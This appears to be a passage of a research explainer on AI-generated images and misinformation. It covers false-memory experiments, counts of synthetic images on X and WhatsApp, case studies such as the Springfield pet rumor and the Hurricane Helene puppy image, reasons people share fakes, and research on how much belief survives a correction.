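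Finally, the researchers asked about details of the original photographs. These are the average results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions:

| What people saw the second time | False answers out of 12 | Correct answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 |
| AI videos of edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 |

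People who saw edited stills gave 1.67 times as many false answers as the control group, or about one and a half more false memories per person. People who saw videos of the edited photographs gave 2.05 times as many, or about two and a half more per person. They were also more confident in their false memories, by a factor of 1.19. Edits to the people in the photographs produced the most false memories.

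Everyone saw the second set of pictures labeled "AI-enhanced image," and the label did not prevent the errors. The experiment can't show whether it reduced them, because no group saw the pictures without it. The memories were also only minutes old, and some participants may have remembered both pictures but forgotten which came first. That confusion would still matter outside the experiment, because a witness who mistakes a later picture for the event will describe the event incorrectly.

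The result applies to people who were there, since anyone else has no memory of the event to distort. A neighbor who walked past a brawl and later saw an altered picture of it might sincerely recall a knife that nobody had. Other members would then count her account as independent confirmation of the picture, although her memory of the knife came from the picture.

### Text, AI image or real video

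Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, found that false stories with AI images were not generally more persuasive than the same stories in plain text. In December 2023, they showed 982 Americans mock news articles on two subjects. One article falsely claimed that a missile had struck flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014. The other invented a peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Some people read only the text, while others saw the story with an AI-generated still or a real video taken out of context. Participants rated how credible the article was, how likely they were to engage with it, and how it made them feel.

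For the MH370 story, the three versions did not differ on any of these measures, and people found all of them less credible than genuine news. For the Ukraine story, people found the out-of-context video more credible than the text or the AI image, and were more willing to engage with it than with the text. Emotional reactions again did not differ between versions. People who were generally prone to believing in conspiracies were more likely to believe the MH370 story in every version, but were not more likely to believe the Ukraine story.

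The claim that a crude trick with old video beats an AI still therefore rests on one of the two topics. Even on that topic, a published summary of Hameleers and van der Meer describes the video's lead over AI images as "smaller or marginal" compared with its lead over text. The study had nine groups of about 109 people each, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for AI images as well. The stills also came from 2023 generators, which were weaker than those that reduced Tan and colleagues' participants to guessing.

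Earlier work gives no reason to expect that video is always more convincing than other formats. In *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025) ran experiments with 874 and 733 people on "cheapfakes," which reuse authentic footage deceptively and don't require AI. The edited videos were no more credible than false text or still images. Hameleers and van der Meer think the subject matters, and that out-of-context video works best on polarizing issues. But Ukraine and MH370 also differ in other ways, including the amount of plausible war footage available, so two subjects are too few to identify the cause.

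Credibility ratings may also not capture all of the harm. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment in which 802 people saw a politician deliver the same false message in a deepfake (a video made with machine learning), a crudely edited video or a real video presented in a false context. People rated the deepfake and the crude edit as not very credible, but both still left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician.

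### How much a picture should count

How much a picture should raise belief depends on how often such a picture would turn up if the story were false. Suppose 1,000 rumors like the one about the Lancaster bridge reach a group and 5 percent of them, or 50, are true. If somebody photographs the collapse in half of the true cases, 25 true rumors come with a picture.

Before AI, a convincing picture of a particular bridge in ruins was hard to make. Suppose 2 percent of the 950 false rumors, or 19, had a convincing picture, along with 25 true ones. A picture then raised the chance that a rumor was true from 5 percent to about 57 percent. If anyone can now make such a picture in a minute and 30 percent of false rumors have one, that is 285 false rumors with pictures and the same 25 true ones. The chance that a rumor with a picture is true falls to about 8 percent.

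| Share of false rumors with such a picture | True rumors with a picture | False rumors with a picture | Chance that a pictured rumor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 10% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 30% | 25 | 285 | 8% |
| 50% | 25 | 475 | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. The picture can be equally sharp in every row, and the rows differ only in how easily a false rumor acquires one. In the last row, false rumors have pictures as often as true ones do, so a picture is no evidence that a rumor is true. Even an 8 percent chance that the rumor is true could justify stopping the trains, as Network Rail did.

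In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that viewers learn less from video once realistic fakes are common. He draws on an account by Brian Skyrms in which a signal carries information by changing how probable something is. When viewers can't rule out that a video of an event is fake, it changes the event's probability less, even if the video is genuine.

Other philosophers think Fallis overstates the loss. *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves* replies that photographs are stronger evidence than he allows. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* argues that trust in recordings has always depended partly on social norms, and that people were manipulating photographs long before AI. The points about norms and history both fit the table, since there was always some chance that a photograph was misleading, and that chance varied with who was showing it.

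In a closed group, the same picture can belong in different rows. If a neighbor writes that she took it from her window five minutes ago, it could be fake only if she were lying to friends, and 2 percent may still be about right. If the picture has passed through four groups and nobody knows who took it, 30 percent is more realistic. Easily made fakes most weaken the evidence from pictures whose source is unknown.

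Synthetic images also matter more for some subjects than for others. Someone spreading a rumor about a car crash could always use a photograph of a different crash, as happened in the Bradford hoax, so pictures of generic events were already weak evidence. Nobody could use a real photograph of Carlisle Bridge in ruins, because the bridge had never collapsed. AI has therefore done the most to weaken pictures of particular places and people as evidence, and local rumors tend to be about particular places and people.

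### Whether people adjust

People have become suspicious of pictures, but their suspicion doesn't help them tell real from fake. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read the same news article about protests in California, with either the original press photograph or a closely matched AI image. The researchers then asked participants whether the picture was AI-generated. When it had no credit or label, 47.2 percent of those shown the real photograph said yes, as did 45.8 percent of those shown the AI image.

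People had to answer yes or no, so some of the 47 percent were probably guessing, and the question itself may have made them suspicious. Still, the figures were nearly identical, so their answers were almost no help in telling real photographs from fakes. In the 30 percent row of the table, a viewer with those error rates who discarded every picture that looked synthetic would keep about 13 of the 25 real photographs and 154 of the 285 fakes. A remaining rumor would still have about an 8 percent chance of being true, and the viewer would have discarded nearly half of the real photographs.

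Adena and colleagues found little sign that people sensibly lower their trust in pictures of unknown origin while mostly keeping their trust in well-sourced ones. Adding the photographer's and agency's names to the real photograph reduced the share who thought it was AI-generated only from 47.2 to 42.9 percent. But a credit is easy to overlook, and most people have no personal relationship with a press agency. They might respond differently to a photograph from a sister who was at the scene.

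Suspicion of a picture is also linked to how people judge the source. Adena and colleagues offered readers a newsletter from the outlet that published the article. The type of picture made little difference to sign-ups on average, but people who believed the picture was synthetic were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and thought less of the outlet, even when the photograph was real. The study did not randomly assign this belief, so some people may have called the photograph fake because they already distrusted the outlet.

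In a closed group, suspicion hurts the member with a true story. Someone who posts a genuine photograph of floodwater across the only road out of a village needs the others to believe it quickly. If they have learned to treat every dramatic picture as a probable fake, some will drive to the flooded road to check.

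## How far do synthetic images spread, and why do people share ones they know are fake?

Most misleading pictures people catch online are still real photographs with false captions. Synthetic images are less common, but there are many more of them than in 2023. On X, they appear among the most popular misleading posts more often than you would expect from their numbers. Some people who share them know they are fake, so a correction may give them no reason to take the images down.

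### Counting fakes on X

The largest count comes from the notes that volunteers write about posts on X. Chrysidis and colleagues downloaded the notes written between January 2021 and January 2026 and kept the 1.8 million in which volunteers called a post misleading. They selected the notes that mentioned an image or video and retrieved the posts, excluding deleted posts and posts from suspended accounts. The dataset, CONVEX, contains 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos.

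| Kind of picture | Share of images | Virality ratio, images | Share of videos | Virality ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its total of reposts, likes and replies was in the top 1 percent for that month. They calculated the virality ratio by dividing each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts. A ratio of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as it is overall. Suppose volunteers flag 2,000 images in a month and 320 of them are synthetic. The top 1 percent is 20 posts, of which about 3 would be synthetic at a ratio of 1 and about 5 at a ratio of 1.56.

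With so few viral posts a month, the ratio jumps around, but synthetic images were overrepresented in most months.

Chrysidis and colleagues put likes, reposts and replies on a common scale and found that synthetic images drew relatively more likes, while miscaptioned pictures drew relatively more reposts and replies. So people tend to approve of synthetic images and argue about miscaptioned ones. Likes help a post spread on X because the platform's ranking system favors popular posts. WhatsApp has no such ranking, and a picture reaches a new group only if someone forwards it, so synthetic images may not have this advantage in family chats.

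### What flagged posts can't show

CONVEX includes only posts that somebody thought deserved a note, so the 16.3 percent is a share of flagged images. It doesn't measure how many of X's pictures are synthetic or how many synthetic pictures mislead anyone. A fake that fooled everybody would be missing from the dataset. Some flagged posts may also have been accurate, since the dataset includes notes that other users never approved.

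Flagging could also exaggerate how far synthetic images spread, because volunteers can flag only what they see. If they flag miscaptioned photographs regardless of popularity, but synthetic images mainly after many people have fallen for them, synthetic images will look more viral than they are.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers only posts with notes that other users had approved. Of 82,076 such posts from January 2023 to January 2025, 7.33 percent contained AI-generated material. This is less than half the CONVEX figure for images, partly because nearly a third of the other posts had no picture or video. The paper's figures imply that about 9 percent of posts with images were AI-generated. Growth in synthetic images during 2025 probably explains much of the remaining gap. CONVEX contains 1,524 synthetic images from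 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, although X's notes program was also expanding in those years.

Drolsbach and colleagues also found that AI posts spread further, receiving on average 17 percent more reposts and 48 percent more likes than other misleading posts. After they adjusted for topic, tone, media type and the author's followers, the gaps were 16 percent for reposts and 19 percent for likes. Adjustment can't remove the flagging problem, but both studies found a difference in the same direction using different samples and measures.

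Other counts from 2025 and 2026 are similar. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* found words related to AI in 1.5 percent of X's notes around the 2024 American election and in 7 to 8 percent in early 2026, when false footage of the war in Iran was spreading. Some of these notes may be wrong, since people sometimes call real footage fake when they dislike what it shows. But a word search also misses fakes, because about 40 percent of the notes on synthetic images in CONVEX never mention AI.

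*FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a report by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), found that 210 of the 1,361 fact-checks its members in the EU and Norway published in June 2026, or 15 percent, concerned content created or manipulated with AI. Earlier EDMO reports put the share at 12 percent for October 2025 (EDMO, 2025), 16 percent for December (EDMO, 2026) and 17 percent for February 2026. Members published 210 AI fact-checks in October, 252 in December, 211 in February and 210 in June. The share was higher in June than in October only because members published fewer fact-checks about everything else. Fact-checkers have limited time, so the similar monthly counts may reflect how many fakes they can check more than how many there are.

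The AI share was no more than a fifth in any of these counts of flagged material, but it was higher in a count that didn't start from flagged posts. Italy News' *AI slopaganda* describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, which searched TikTok for 13 hashtags, such as #pope and #health, in Germany, Spain and Poland in June 2025. About 25 percent of the results included AI-generated images. That indicates how often people encounter synthetic pictures, though many of them may not accompany a false claim.

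### Counting fakes in private chats

Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard reported in Nature in 2024 that they had collected about two million WhatsApp messages from nearly 500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh who agreed to donate them. The messages came mostly from private groups and were sent between August and October 2023. The researchers examined all 1,858 messages that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times," a tag for messages at least five forwards away from the original sender. Fewer than two dozen of these, about 1 percent, contained AI-generated images or video. One set of pictures showed a gleaming, nonexistent new railway station in the city of Ayodhya.

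That 1 percent isn't comparable with the figures from X, because the WhatsApp sample also included harmless messages. Data from *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) allow a fairer comparison. A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 widely forwarded items sent in groups in the same state between October and December 2023, and classed 401, or 20 percent, as misinformation. If the same proportion held in the earlier sample, it contained about 370 false items. AI would then account for at most 6 percent of them, close to the 7 percent that Drolsbach and colleagues found on X. That estimate assumes that Garimella and Chauchard missed no fakes, but they looked mainly for visible flaws and may have missed some.

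Liu and colleagues also estimated that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda reached more groups, through longer chains of forwarding, than ordinary messages did. The median group had 104 members, and many groups discussed politics, religion or caste, so these weren't mostly family chats.

Family chats may play a smaller part than political groups in spreading viral content. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected 1,391 viral messages from private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Groups of relatives and friends were among the most common, but political and activist groups were key sources of the viral messages. Misinformation made up more than 25 percent of the viral messages in India, 30 percent in Indonesia and 10 percent in Colombia. The samples were small and unusual, and the Indian one came from 31 men in a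 single village.

The WhatsApp figures for AI are also old. During India's 2024 election, Garimella told the news site Context that "maybe 1%" of the content he had seen was AI-generated. He argued in a draft paper, *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, that AI made little difference because India's ruling party already had a large network for spreading content, and spreading it was harder than making it. Image generators have since become much better and easier to use. Alt News' *Deepfakes and AI supercharged disinformation, propaganda in 2025 like never before* describes a fake picture of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi with a woman. Alt News' fact-checkers made a very similar one from an old photograph.

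Mentions of AI in X's notes grew about fivefold between the 2024 election and early 2026. If AI's share of viral WhatsApp messages had grown as fast, it would have risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent by now. This is only a guess, because X pays some users according to how many people see their posts, which encourages them to post dramatic fakes, and WhatsApp groups don't pay anyone this way.

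### The cats of Springfield

The rumor about pets in Springfield, Ohio, began without a synthetic image. In late summer 2024, a resident named Erika Lee posted in a private Facebook group called "Springfield Ohio Crime and Information" about a missing cat that belonged to a friend of her neighbor's daughter. According to the post, the owner discovered that Haitians living nearby had strung the animal up in a tree and were butchering it for food. Scripps News' *How memes helped fuel an unfounded rumor about Haitians eating pets* dates the post to early September, and PolitiFact dates it to late August. Many Haitians had recently moved to the city, which had put pressure on health care, schools and housing.

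Lee heard the story fourth hand. Her neighbor, Kimberly Newton, told NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that the cat's owner was an acquaintance of a friend, and that the friend had heard the story from another source. "I don't have any proof," Newton said, according to Dayton Daily News' *Woman who posted viral Springfield cat-eating claims*. The Daily Beast's *Ohio Migrant Pet-Eating Conspiracy's Patient Zero Heard It Fourth Hand* describes Lee's post as reasonably clear about how indirect the story was. On September 5, someone posted a screenshot of the post on X, where readers couldn't ask Lee or Newton what they knew.

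Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, then repeated the claim, and it spread much further after the presidential debate on September 10. People looking for proof linked to the case of a woman accused of killing and eating a cat, but she was an American citizen and the case was in Canton, about 170 miles away. Meanwhile, according to OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024), AI-generated pictures of Trump cuddling cats and ducks flooded X and other platforms popular with Republicans.

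People cited the Canton case as evidence for the claim about pets in Springfield, much as they might share a real photo with a false caption. The synthetic pictures were not evidence about Springfield, and a viewer could enjoy one of Trump holding a duck without believing it was real. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, described such images to OPB as one more way for supporters to take part in a campaign. "It's cheap, it's easy, it's entertaining, so why wouldn't you?" she said. A fact-check of such a picture has almost nothing to correct, but each picture repeated the claim about pets, and repetition can make a claim more believable.

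Lee, by contrast, deleted her post. She told NBC News that she had no firsthand knowledge of any such incident and that the story "just exploded into something I didn't mean to happen," NBC Bay Area reports. On this evidence, the rumor began as a neighbor's sincere warning and became a way of showing political loyalty once it reached people with no connection to Springfield. Haitian residents were harmed either way. PolitiFact describes a doctor from Haiti, now working as a nurse assistant at the local hospital, who learned of the rumor when a co-worker showed it to him on Facebook.

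### The girl with the puppy

After Hurricane Helene flooded parts of the southeastern United States in fall 2024, people shared a picture of a distressed girl in a boat holding a puppy. Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) found that some captions placed her in North Carolina, where storms and flooding had killed at least 100 people.

On October 3, Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee from Georgia, posted the picture on X and wrote that it was "seared into my mind." NBC News' *Fake images of hurricane survivors have become a bizarre meme* reports that a crowd note later added to her post listed signs of AI, such as an unnatural sheen and a man in the background who seemed to be missing a limb. Kremer replied that she didn't know where the picture came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter." She said she was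 keeping it up because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through right now." Know Your Meme's *AI-Generated Rescue Images From Hurricane Milton* reports that her post gained more than 1,600 reposts and 4,900 likes within a week.

Senator Mike Lee of Utah shared the same picture but later deleted it, according to PetaPixel's *AI Images are Causing Havoc for People Affected by Hurricane Helene* (2024). The other politician, from the same party, left it up. A senator may have more to lose from looking gullible, or Lee may have cared more about the facts.

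Other people gave the picture different captions. The Dispatch quotes a user with more than 130,000 followers who claimed the girl had "lost her family in the North Carolina hurricane." Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy caught in Hurricane* quotes a conservative columnist, Buzz Patterson, who wrote, "Our government has failed us again."

Proof that the picture was fake affects each caption differently. The claim about the girl's family is false, because there was no girl. Patterson's complaint is an opinion about the government, which he could still hold without a picture. Kremer's point that people were suffering was true, but she first presented the picture as a photograph of a real child and treated it as an illustration of real events only after the correction. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Matthew Barnidge, a professor, who says Western philosophy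 has echoes of this separation between facts and a deeper truth. Treating the picture as an illustration doesn't make it harmless, because an illustration can make a claim seem truer even when it isn't evidence for it.

404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the Fuck It Era of AI-Generated Slop* argues that some sharers knew the image was synthetic and kept using it because it supported their political view that the Biden administration had failed the storm's victims. Critics of the sharers posted their own synthetic images of absurd rescues to mock the original.

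### What people get from sharing a fake

People can share a picture to show which side they are on, to express sympathy or anger, or to amuse their friends. Researchers call this expressive sharing. These reasons for sharing depend only partly on whether the picture is real, so a correction can change what someone believes without changing what they post.

Suppose a woman would get 3 points of satisfaction from posting the picture of the girl, and she thinks there is a 20 percent chance it is fake. If she would lose 10 points in embarrassment for sharing a fake, her expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which is less than 3, so she posts it. A correction then convinces her that the picture is certainly fake. Her expected loss rises to 10 points, and she deletes it. Now suppose her friends don't mind fakes, and she would lose only 1 point in embarrassment. She posts the picture, believes the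 same correction just as fully, and leaves the picture up because 3 is still more than 1.

How much sharing a fake hurts someone's reputation depends on the audience. Members of a politically mixed neighborhood group may hold it against the person who shared it, while party activists may admire the sentiment and ignore the error. Activists may also think less of a member who apologizes to the other side.

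Sympathy and a wish for company also lead people to respond to fakes. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study of 12 public Facebook pages that regularly posted AI-generated pictures, often of elderly couples, neglected children or rural life. Márk Miskolczi, a researcher at Corvinus University of Budapest, collected 146 images from March and April 2025 and, after removing suspected bots and meaningless remarks, 8,922 comments. Birthday wishes made up 22 percent of the comments, encouraging messages 20 percent and religious remarks 17 percent.

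Many commenters probably thought the people in the pictures were real. But Miskolczi also told the psychology news site PsyPost that many commented to connect with others or feel less alone (Dolan, 2026, *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*). He argued that supportive comments make a picture look genuine to the next visitor, so even a person who comments only to be friendly can help deceive others. Miskolczi inferred commenters' reasons from what they wrote and didn't question them, so the study can't establish how many believed the pictures. He also studied comments, and someone who wishes a stranger happy birthday may not share the picture.

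Evidence from private groups is mostly anecdotal. DW, the German broadcaster, spoke to an Indian man about quarrels in his family's WhatsApp group, where relatives added "forwarded as received" to messages. He asked why anyone would pass on information they didn't fully trust. One answer is that the phrase lets them share a story without vouching for it, so they risk less embarrassment if it is false. Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about research on the subject, explains that children learn to defer to their elders and don't question what a parent or uncle forwards. A nephew may therefore forward his uncle's picture out of respect, even if he doubts it.

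Some people share fakes for money. Brookings notes that X's payments reward sensational content, and that AI videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks of the war in Iran. Many of the pages Miskolczi studied behaved like content farms, which mass-produce posts to earn advertising revenue. The owners already know their pictures are fake, so a correction can't affect them unless it reduces their audience or income.

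### Are people simply inattentive?

The rival explanation is that most people who share fakes don't know they are fake and don't stop to consider it. Drolsbach and colleagues cite research that attributes sharing to limited attention to accuracy and unwillingness to make the effort to check. If so, people would rather not spread falsehoods, and a timely reminder would stop many of them. Miskolczi's finding that crude images drew strong reactions when the story was moving fits this explanation, since a careful look would have exposed many of them. Senator Lee's decision to delete the picture fits it too.

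Garimella and colleagues found that false messages often kept circulating on WhatsApp after fact-checkers had debunked them. People may not have cared that the messages were false, or they may never have seen the fact-check in their private groups. On X, the first Community Note on a synthetic image typically appears about half a day after the post, when many people have already shared it without seeing a warning.

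Inattention doesn't explain everything. People who forget to consider accuracy should share believable and unbelievable posts about equally, all else equal. Drolsbach and colleagues found that less believable misleading posts received more likes and views than more believable ones, after adjusting for topic and media type. AI posts were also less believable on average and spread further. That fits people enjoying pictures they don't believe. But a language model rated believability, and the researchers had told it that all the posts were misleading, which may have lowered its ratings. Some of the popular unbelievable posts were probably also jokes.

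Kremer's reply is the clearest evidence that inattention isn't the only reason people share fakes, because she had seen the correction and answered it. But journalists write about people who defend a fake in public, and hardly ever about the many who quietly delete one or never learn that it was fake. The Helene and Springfield cases therefore show that some people knowingly share fakes, but not how common this is. The counts from X and WhatsApp don't record what sharers believed.

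Inattention probably explains much of the first wave of sharing, when a picture is new and people react quickly, while self-expression probably matters more among those who keep sharing after a correction. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of participants that a picture is fake before they decide whether to send it to a real group chat. Anyone who still sent it with a sincere caption would have a motive other than mistaken belief. This would probably be more common with political pictures than with pictures of damaged bridges, because few people gain anything by sharing a picture of a collapsed bridge once their neighbors know it is standing.

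## How much of a false belief survives a correction?

In most experiments, a correction weakens a false claim's influence but doesn't eliminate it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have studied it since the 1980s, often with a made-up story about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published the fire story in 1988. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 61 University of Michigan students a version of it in a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation. The students read that there had been a short circuit near a closet. They learned from the fifth message that the closet held oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders, which made careless storage the obvious explanation for the fire. The eleventh message was a correction stating that there had been no paint or gas in the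 closet.

Two other groups read slightly different booklets. One got no correction, and its eleventh message reported that some injured firefighters had left the hospital. The other read that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. This group saw the same words as the others, but the items were in a place where they couldn't explain the fire.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered ten questions about stated facts and ten that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or the toxic fumes. A coder who didn't know which booklet each student had read counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas or blamed carelessness.

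Students who got no correction gave 3.88 such answers on average, and those who got a correction gave 3.40. Students who read about the store across the street gave 1.13. This last group scored above zero because anyone might guess that carelessness caused a fire.

Eighty percent of the corrected students recalled the correction. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what caused the fire, only 13 percent of all the students blamed the paint and gas. The false claim showed up mainly when students had to explain something else, like the fumes.

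### The share that remains

The three groups make it possible to calculate how much of the claim's influence survived:

share remaining = (corrected − never exposed) / (uncorrected − never exposed)

The bottom of the fraction is how far the claim moved people in the first place, and the top is how far from their starting point they still are after the correction. A share of 0 means that the correction worked completely, and a share of 1 means that it did nothing. For the warehouse fire, the result is

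(3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13) = 2.27 / 2.75 ≈ 0.83

so about 83 percent of the influence remained. With only about 20 students in each group, the small drop from 3.88 to 3.40 could easily be chance.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a replacement explanation helps. Some learned both that the closet was empty and that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which pointed to arson.

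| What students read | Answers fitting the paint-and-gas story | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 100% |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 92% |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 23% |
| No paint or gas, signs of arson | 2.10 | 0% |

The 92 percent is probably a little too high. The students in the bottom row had arson to explain the fire, so they had less reason to blame carelessness than students with no explanation would have had. The large gap between 92 and 23 percent is still the main evidence for the standard advice to say what did happen as well as what didn't.

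Students who read the arson explanation still remembered the paint and gas. The coder counted an average of 3.25 direct mentions of those materials that these students left unchallenged, against 3.47 for students who got no correction. Some of these mentions came from the memory test, where students were repeating the story, so they may be weak evidence of what students believed.

The advantage of a replacement explanation is also less certain than the table suggests. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the experiment online with 78 Americans, who typed their answers. This time a plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, and so did a correction that gave arson as the cause instead. The data were inconclusive on whether adding arson worked better. No participants read a version without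 the paint and gas, so the share of the false belief that survived correction is unknown.

### Why the claim outlives its correction

Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, describe two main explanations for why people keep relying on a corrected claim. In the model-updating account, people build a mental model of what happened, in which each event causes the next. Removing the paint and gas leaves the explosions and fumes without a cause, and people would rather use a faulty explanation than have none. In the selective retrieval account, people store both the claim and its correction, but a question about the fumes may make them recall only the claim.

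The result for the store across the street supports the first account. Eighty percent of the students who read about the store could recall what it sold, but they rarely used that information to explain the fire, so having it in memory was not enough. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, also found that an immediate correction worked no better than a late one. This counts against an older theory, which predicts that an immediate correction should work better because people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and then fail to revise them.

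Selective retrieval could still explain the result even though most students recalled the correction, because asking "did you notice any corrections?" prompts people to remember one in a way that asking about toxic fumes doesn't. Both accounts could be true. Selective retrieval supports reminding people of the correction, while the other account supports giving them a replacement explanation.

People may also doubt the correction. A reader who learns first that the closet held gas cylinders and later that it didn't has two conflicting reports and no explanation of how the first arose, so giving the first some weight isn't obviously irrational. Connor Desai and Reimers tested whether an explanation helps by presenting the fire to 365 people as a series of tweets. Some learned only that the claim was false, while others also learned that it came from a lie or an honest mistake. All three corrections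 reduced references to the paint and gas, but explaining where the falsehood came from reduced them no further. A second experiment, which included a new story about a van crash, gave the same result.

The Lancaster bridge rumor shows what a replacement explanation might look like in a neighborhood group. Members knew that the trains had stopped. "The bridge isn't damaged" doesn't explain why, so someone may suspect that the railway is hiding something. "Network Rail stopped the trains to check the bridge because of a fake picture" does explain it. Many rumors can't be corrected this way because nobody yet knows the true explanation, such as who broke into the cars or why the men were in the van.

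Rumors about people may work differently, because a claim about someone's character often isn't needed to explain anything. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were neutral, such as that he liked to sing in the car, but one claimed, for example, that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. The researchers later retracted this claim for some people. They also added a statement that fitted the affair, such as that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist, but still found only mixed evidence that the retracted claim affected what people thought of John. A neighbor might still trust a teenager less after learning that a picture of him breaking into a car was fake, but the experiments don't show that this usually happens.

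### How a large effect can leave a large remainder

The size of a correction's effect and the share of a belief that remains are separate measures. Suppose people rate the chance that a bridge has collapsed from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20. One rumor is very convincing and another is weak:

| | Never heard it | Heard it | Heard it, then corrected | Effect of correction | Share remaining |
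|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing rumor | 10 | 70 | 40 | 30 / 20 = 1.5 | 30 / 60 = 50% |
| Weak rumor | 10 | 20 | 12 | 8 / 20 = 0.4 | 2 / 10 = 20% |

Correcting the convincing rumor has an enormous effect by the usual standards, yet half of the rumor's influence survives. The weak rumor had little influence to begin with, so correcting it has a much smaller effect and leaves almost no influence.

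*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 effects from experiments with 6,878 people and found that corrections reduced belief in false information but did not eliminate it. Presenting false information had a large effect (2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations), as did correcting it (1.14 to 1.33). The influence that remained after correction, which the paper calls persistence, was also large (0.75 to 1.06).

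The effect of the correction and the persistence should add up to the effect of the false information, as 30 and 30 make 60 for the convincing rumor. These figures don't add up, probably because Chan and colleagues averaged each one separately over different comparisons. Using the lower figure in each range, the share of the false information's influence that remains is 31, 40 or 53 percent, depending on which two of the three figures are used. So corrections in these experiments removed roughly half to two-thirds of the influence, far more than the first warehouse experiments suggest.

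According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, some research suggests that corrections of real-world misinformation may be 60 percent less effective than corrections of claims invented for an experiment. People may have believed a real rumor for years and heard it from several friends, but they have no stake in an invented claim.

### The dispute over science claims

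In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had both worked on the 2017 analysis, published another on false claims about science, such as that Covid vaccines contain microchips. It covered 205 effects and about 61,000 people. The average effect was 0.19, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.43, so it was not reliably different from zero. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average fell to 0.11.

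Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the figure combines two different measures. The correction effect compares people who got a correction with people who saw only the false claim, while persistence compares them with people who never saw the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and averaged the two.

For the convincing rumor about the bridge, the correction effect is +1.5 and persistence is −1.5, because belief among corrected people is 30 points lower than among people who saw only the rumor and 30 points higher than among people who never saw it. The average is zero even though the correction lowered belief from 70 to 40. An average of zero therefore means that half of the rumor's influence remained after the correction.

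The psychologist Joe Simmons (2025) makes the same point in *Meaningless Means #4* by imagining someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When he separated the two kinds of result in the corrected data, he found a correction effect of 0.48 and persistence of 0.39. By the formula, that would leave 0.39 / (0.48 + 0.39), or about 45 percent, of the influence. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages because the underlying studies are so different, and the same caution applies to the 45 percent.

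Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the combined figure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They say they never claimed that corrections have no effect, and they put the correction effect at 0.39. But they wanted to know whether corrections undo more of the damage than they leave, and the correction effect alone doesn't show that. A ratio could, but it needs both comparisons from the same experiment, and only 28 percent of the experiments had both. They also found signs of publication bias in both halves of the data. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing, as did studies in which little of the false belief persisted. In the combined data, the two gaps roughly balanced.

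That last argument is weak because two biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average while both remain. The reader still doesn't learn how well corrections work or how much belief persists. But the bias is a good reason to suspect that both 0.39 figures are somewhat too high.

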